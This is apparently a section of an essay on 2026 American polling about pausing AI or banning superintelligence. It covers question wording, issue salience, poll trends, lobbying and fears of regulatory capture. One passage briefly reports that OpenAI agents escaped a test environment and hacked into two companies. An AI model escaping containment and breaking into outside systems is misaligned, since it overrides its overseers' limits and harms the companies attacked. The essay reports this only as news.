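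Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. Because the question combined a pause with a ban, it's unclear from the result how many people would support the ban alone. Respondents also weren't offered a milder policy.

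For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. In these questions, a ban would cover any AI system more powerful than today's.

| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
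| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban | 66% | 21% |

Support for a ban was therefore either 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative. Most voters would choose a ban over no rules, but most would also choose safety standards over a ban, so a campaigner and an AI company can each truthfully cite a majority. Similarly, a proposal to ban a local data centre had 57% support when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative was one with safeguards.

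Other polls suggest that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarised the network's September 2026 poll in those terms. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% of respondents wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, but the only other option was to go quickly and make mistakes.

These questions also leave out many of a treaty's disadvantages. About four in ten Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and only 22% said it was not too or not at all important. Support for a ban would probably fall if pollsters mentioned that the country would lose its lead. It might rise again if they added that inspectors would hold China to the same limits. A campaign that wants to know whether the public supports its treaty should ask about both.

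### Agreement without urgency

Most voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't rank it among their top political issues. A survey of 3,008 registered voters, reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (June 2026), found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. Of all those surveyed, 25% thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

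That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI highly, or roughly one in 13 of those who expected it. Among all voters, about one in 17 ranked AI that highly, so in this poll, believing that AI will probably kill everyone made hardly any difference to whether someone called it a top issue. Some respondents may have said "likely" without much thought. Others may feel that they can do nothing about it, as most people did in the British survey by Cave and colleagues.

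Poll results look very different when pollsters ask about AI on its own. In May, Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 77% of voters in a Fox News poll called government action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. Respondents could call it urgent without ranking it against other issues. Even among worries about AI, existential risk came last, according to Seismic Foundation findings reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

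Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks opinion could change quickly once the danger stops being theoretical. He compares it to abortion, where ending *Roe v. Wade* had long polled badly, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it. If he is right, a film may do little by itself to make the issue more important to people but may affect how they interpret a later crisis, though nobody has tested this for AI.

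### What else happened in 2026

The campaigns had a lot of competition for public attention in 2026, much of it from AI companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traced the industry's change of mood to technical disclosures. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June, the company called for an internationally coordinated way to pause AI development. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs.

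A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand them.

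The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one. The petition is still closer to a treaty than either FLI document the artists signed, because it concerns how countries could check that everyone had slowed down.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that his company had helped shape the wording and he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. By mid-September, the heads of all four leading companies had called for a slowdown, according to Team Human. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump resisted because he feared China would gain an advantage.

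No sign has emerged that a film or a YouTuber persuaded the company staff. Altman said the July break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Many signatories work on AI safety and had known the arguments for years. People who argued in 2023 for persuading companies instead of the public can claim some credit for this.

The public's view of the pace of AI was about the same after these events as before them, even though warnings from inside the industry ought to be more convincing than an actor's. The people giving them know the technology and could lose money from a slowdown. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 71% in a May Economist/YouGov poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*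 (2026). It was 63% in late July (YouGov, 2026) and 64% in a September AP-NORC poll reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

| Interviews | AI is developing too fast | Films and campaigns since the previous poll | Other events since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February | 63% | – | – |
| May | 71% | Pro-Human AI Declaration, *The AI Doc* in cinemas | Claude Mythos |
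| 25–27 July | 63% | Amazon drops *Artificial* | Anthropic's call for a way to pause, OpenAI's escaped agents |
| 24–28 September | 64% | *The AI Doc* on Netflix, second group of Frame fellows | Pacing the Frontier, company heads' calls |

*The AI Doc* probably did not cause the eight-point rise between the first two rows, and the difference between the second and third probably does not mean that news of escaped agents reassured people. Different pollsters word the question differently and offer different answers. Pew, for example, let people say they were not sure. Team Human launched in October, after the last of these polls.

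The best evidence about the first half of the year comes from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), because it interviewed the same 1,241 Americans twice, first in February and March and again in June and July. The cinema run of *The AI Doc*, the news about Mythos and Anthropic's call for a way to pause all fell between the two rounds or during the second. The second round ended two days before OpenAI's disclosure.

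General views of AI changed little. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reported that 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, down from 42% in the spring, a difference that could be chance. In both rounds, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, the largest change on any AI question in these surveys. This may be because people can see data centres being built near them, and some of their neighbours were protesting against them.

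The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities also rose, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Much of the rise in fear about jobs therefore came before the year's most alarming incidents. Creators who cover work and automation may have contributed a little.

Average opinion can also stay steady because opposing influences cancel out. Annenberg found that frequent users of AI were less negative about it, even after adjusting for age, party and education. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reported that the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026. If using AI makes people like it more, the warnings may have stopped opinion from becoming friendlier. It is equally possible that people who already liked AI chose to use it.

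### Why a poll would miss a successful film

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10 million of the roughly 267 million adults in the United States watch a film about superintelligence. Among those viewers, support for a treaty rises by five percentage points. The national figure then rises by:

10 ÷ 267 × 5 ≈ 0.2 percentage points

The AP-NORC poll had 2,140 respondents and a margin of error of plus or minus 2.9 points, so it could not detect a change of 0.2 points, even though a change that size would mean the film had won over 500,000 people. Detecting it would take roughly half a million interviews before the film and another half a million afterwards. At the same rate of persuasion, the 106,000 or so people who probably saw *The AI Doc* in cinemas would have moved the national figure by 0.002 points.

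Asking respondents whether they had seen the film would not help much. Only about 50 people in a sample the size of Annenberg's would have seen it, and they would have chosen to watch it. Ordinary polls can detect only the combined effect of many works. If watching raised support among viewers by five points, campaigners would have to reach about 214 million adults to raise national support by four points.

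### Letters, bills and talks

Public pressure on politicians is easier to count than opinion. Torchbearer Community's *Our impact* reports that supporters have sent 140,000 messages to lawmakers through its work with ControlAI. Torchbearer's part is MicroCommit, a website that gives people small tasks for the cause. MicroCommit has a little over 1,500 users, who would each have had to send about 93 messages to reach that total, so ControlAI's own supporters probably sent most of them.

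For comparison, Congress received no flood of letters after 100 million people watched *The Day After*. But sending a message online takes far less effort than posting a letter did in 1983, and the total does not show how many separate people wrote. Neither group appears to have published how the senders heard about the campaign. Some probably came from sponsored videos, and ControlAI could count them by giving each creator a different link.

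Torchbearer also reports hundreds of lawmakers contacted and dozens of in-person meetings. Even a few letters may matter to an office that has received none about AI. At a meeting in Australia, a politician's staff told one PauseAI volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, and another volunteer got an offer of a meeting with a single letter. These are anecdotes from campaigners, and a meeting doesn't commit a politician to anything.

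ControlAI asks lawmakers to publicly support binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had done so. The group won that support mainly by sending staff to brief them, so artists and creators deserve little of the credit. The parliamentarians were asking for regulation in Britain, which is much weaker than an international ban.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American bill the week before Data for Progress published its September 2026 poll on it. The bill would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had written safety rules, but it has not become law. Sanders has the clearest links to creators of any legislator. He appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, who advised the Frame fellows, and gave Hank Green an interview. These links show him using creators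 to reach the public, but nothing suggests that creators gave him the idea for the bill. When he argued for it, he cited warnings from people who build AI.

Data centres have had a more visible effect on elections. For example, William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan partly by taking up local voters' fears about them. He then called for a pause on both data centres and AI models, a demand close to the treaty campaigners' own. He said that even a 5% chance of a catastrophe such as a rogue AI hacker was too great.

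In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Democrats who had confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% by August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation. Trump has opposed a slowdown instead of adopting Holly Elmore's slogan, so the risk now is that his supporters will come to see a slowdown as a Democratic idea.

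Treaty negotiations have not begun. The closest steps so far are the declaration by 22 countries at the UN in September and the petition by AI company staff, and neither can be traced to an artist or online creator.

### Who might use the public's alarm

Some people in the AI safety movement worry that the campaigns will frighten the public and that others will exploit that fear. They think campaigners are inexperienced in politics and will lose control of the support they build to more skilled companies, politicians or foreign governments. They compare AI regulation to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to restrain the railways and which the railways later used against their competitors.

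In their AI version of this story, the leading companies form a group to regulate themselves and get seats on the panel that decides which research is allowed. The panel then stops everyone else's research while the companies continue under an exemption for "safety" work. Most voters who had supported a treaty see that one exists and stop worrying. The world is still heading for superintelligence, with fewer companies in control of it.

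Parts of this are plausible. OpenAI helped to word a petition about slowing its own industry, although its staff may be sincere. Industry-backed political groups already accuse campaigners of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for banning a data centre fell by 19 points once safeguards were offered, which suggests that a company could easily redirect public opposition. A founder of PauseAI's Australian branch also estimates that about half of those who join the movement care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI.

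Defenders of public campaigning reply that concern about AI is growing anyway, and that if campaigners don't organise it, others will use it. They add that even a treaty distorted by companies might slow the race. The sceptics answer that such a treaty could instead entrench those companies or leave China with the lead. PauseAI proposes training members of local groups to understand one specific demand, so that they would notice if a politician offered something weaker. This might work for committed volunteers but would do little for the millions who have only watched a video.

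PauseAI also argues that politicians need a constituency before they will act, because even a sympathetic legislator has little reason to take on a powerful industry without one. AI companies have so much money at stake that they will lobby on their own, but the people who would benefit from a pause are scattered across the population, and someone has to organise them.

US export controls are a partial counterexample to the claim that politicians never act without public pressure. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to comply with them, as Nolan reported, although no mass movement had demanded it. PauseAI's organisers concede that governments sometimes act without public pressure, but they point out that an official can reverse such a decision as easily as make it. Anthropic did restore access after several weeks. A treaty would have to survive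 changes of government in several countries, which is a better reason to build public support than the claim that politicians never act without it.
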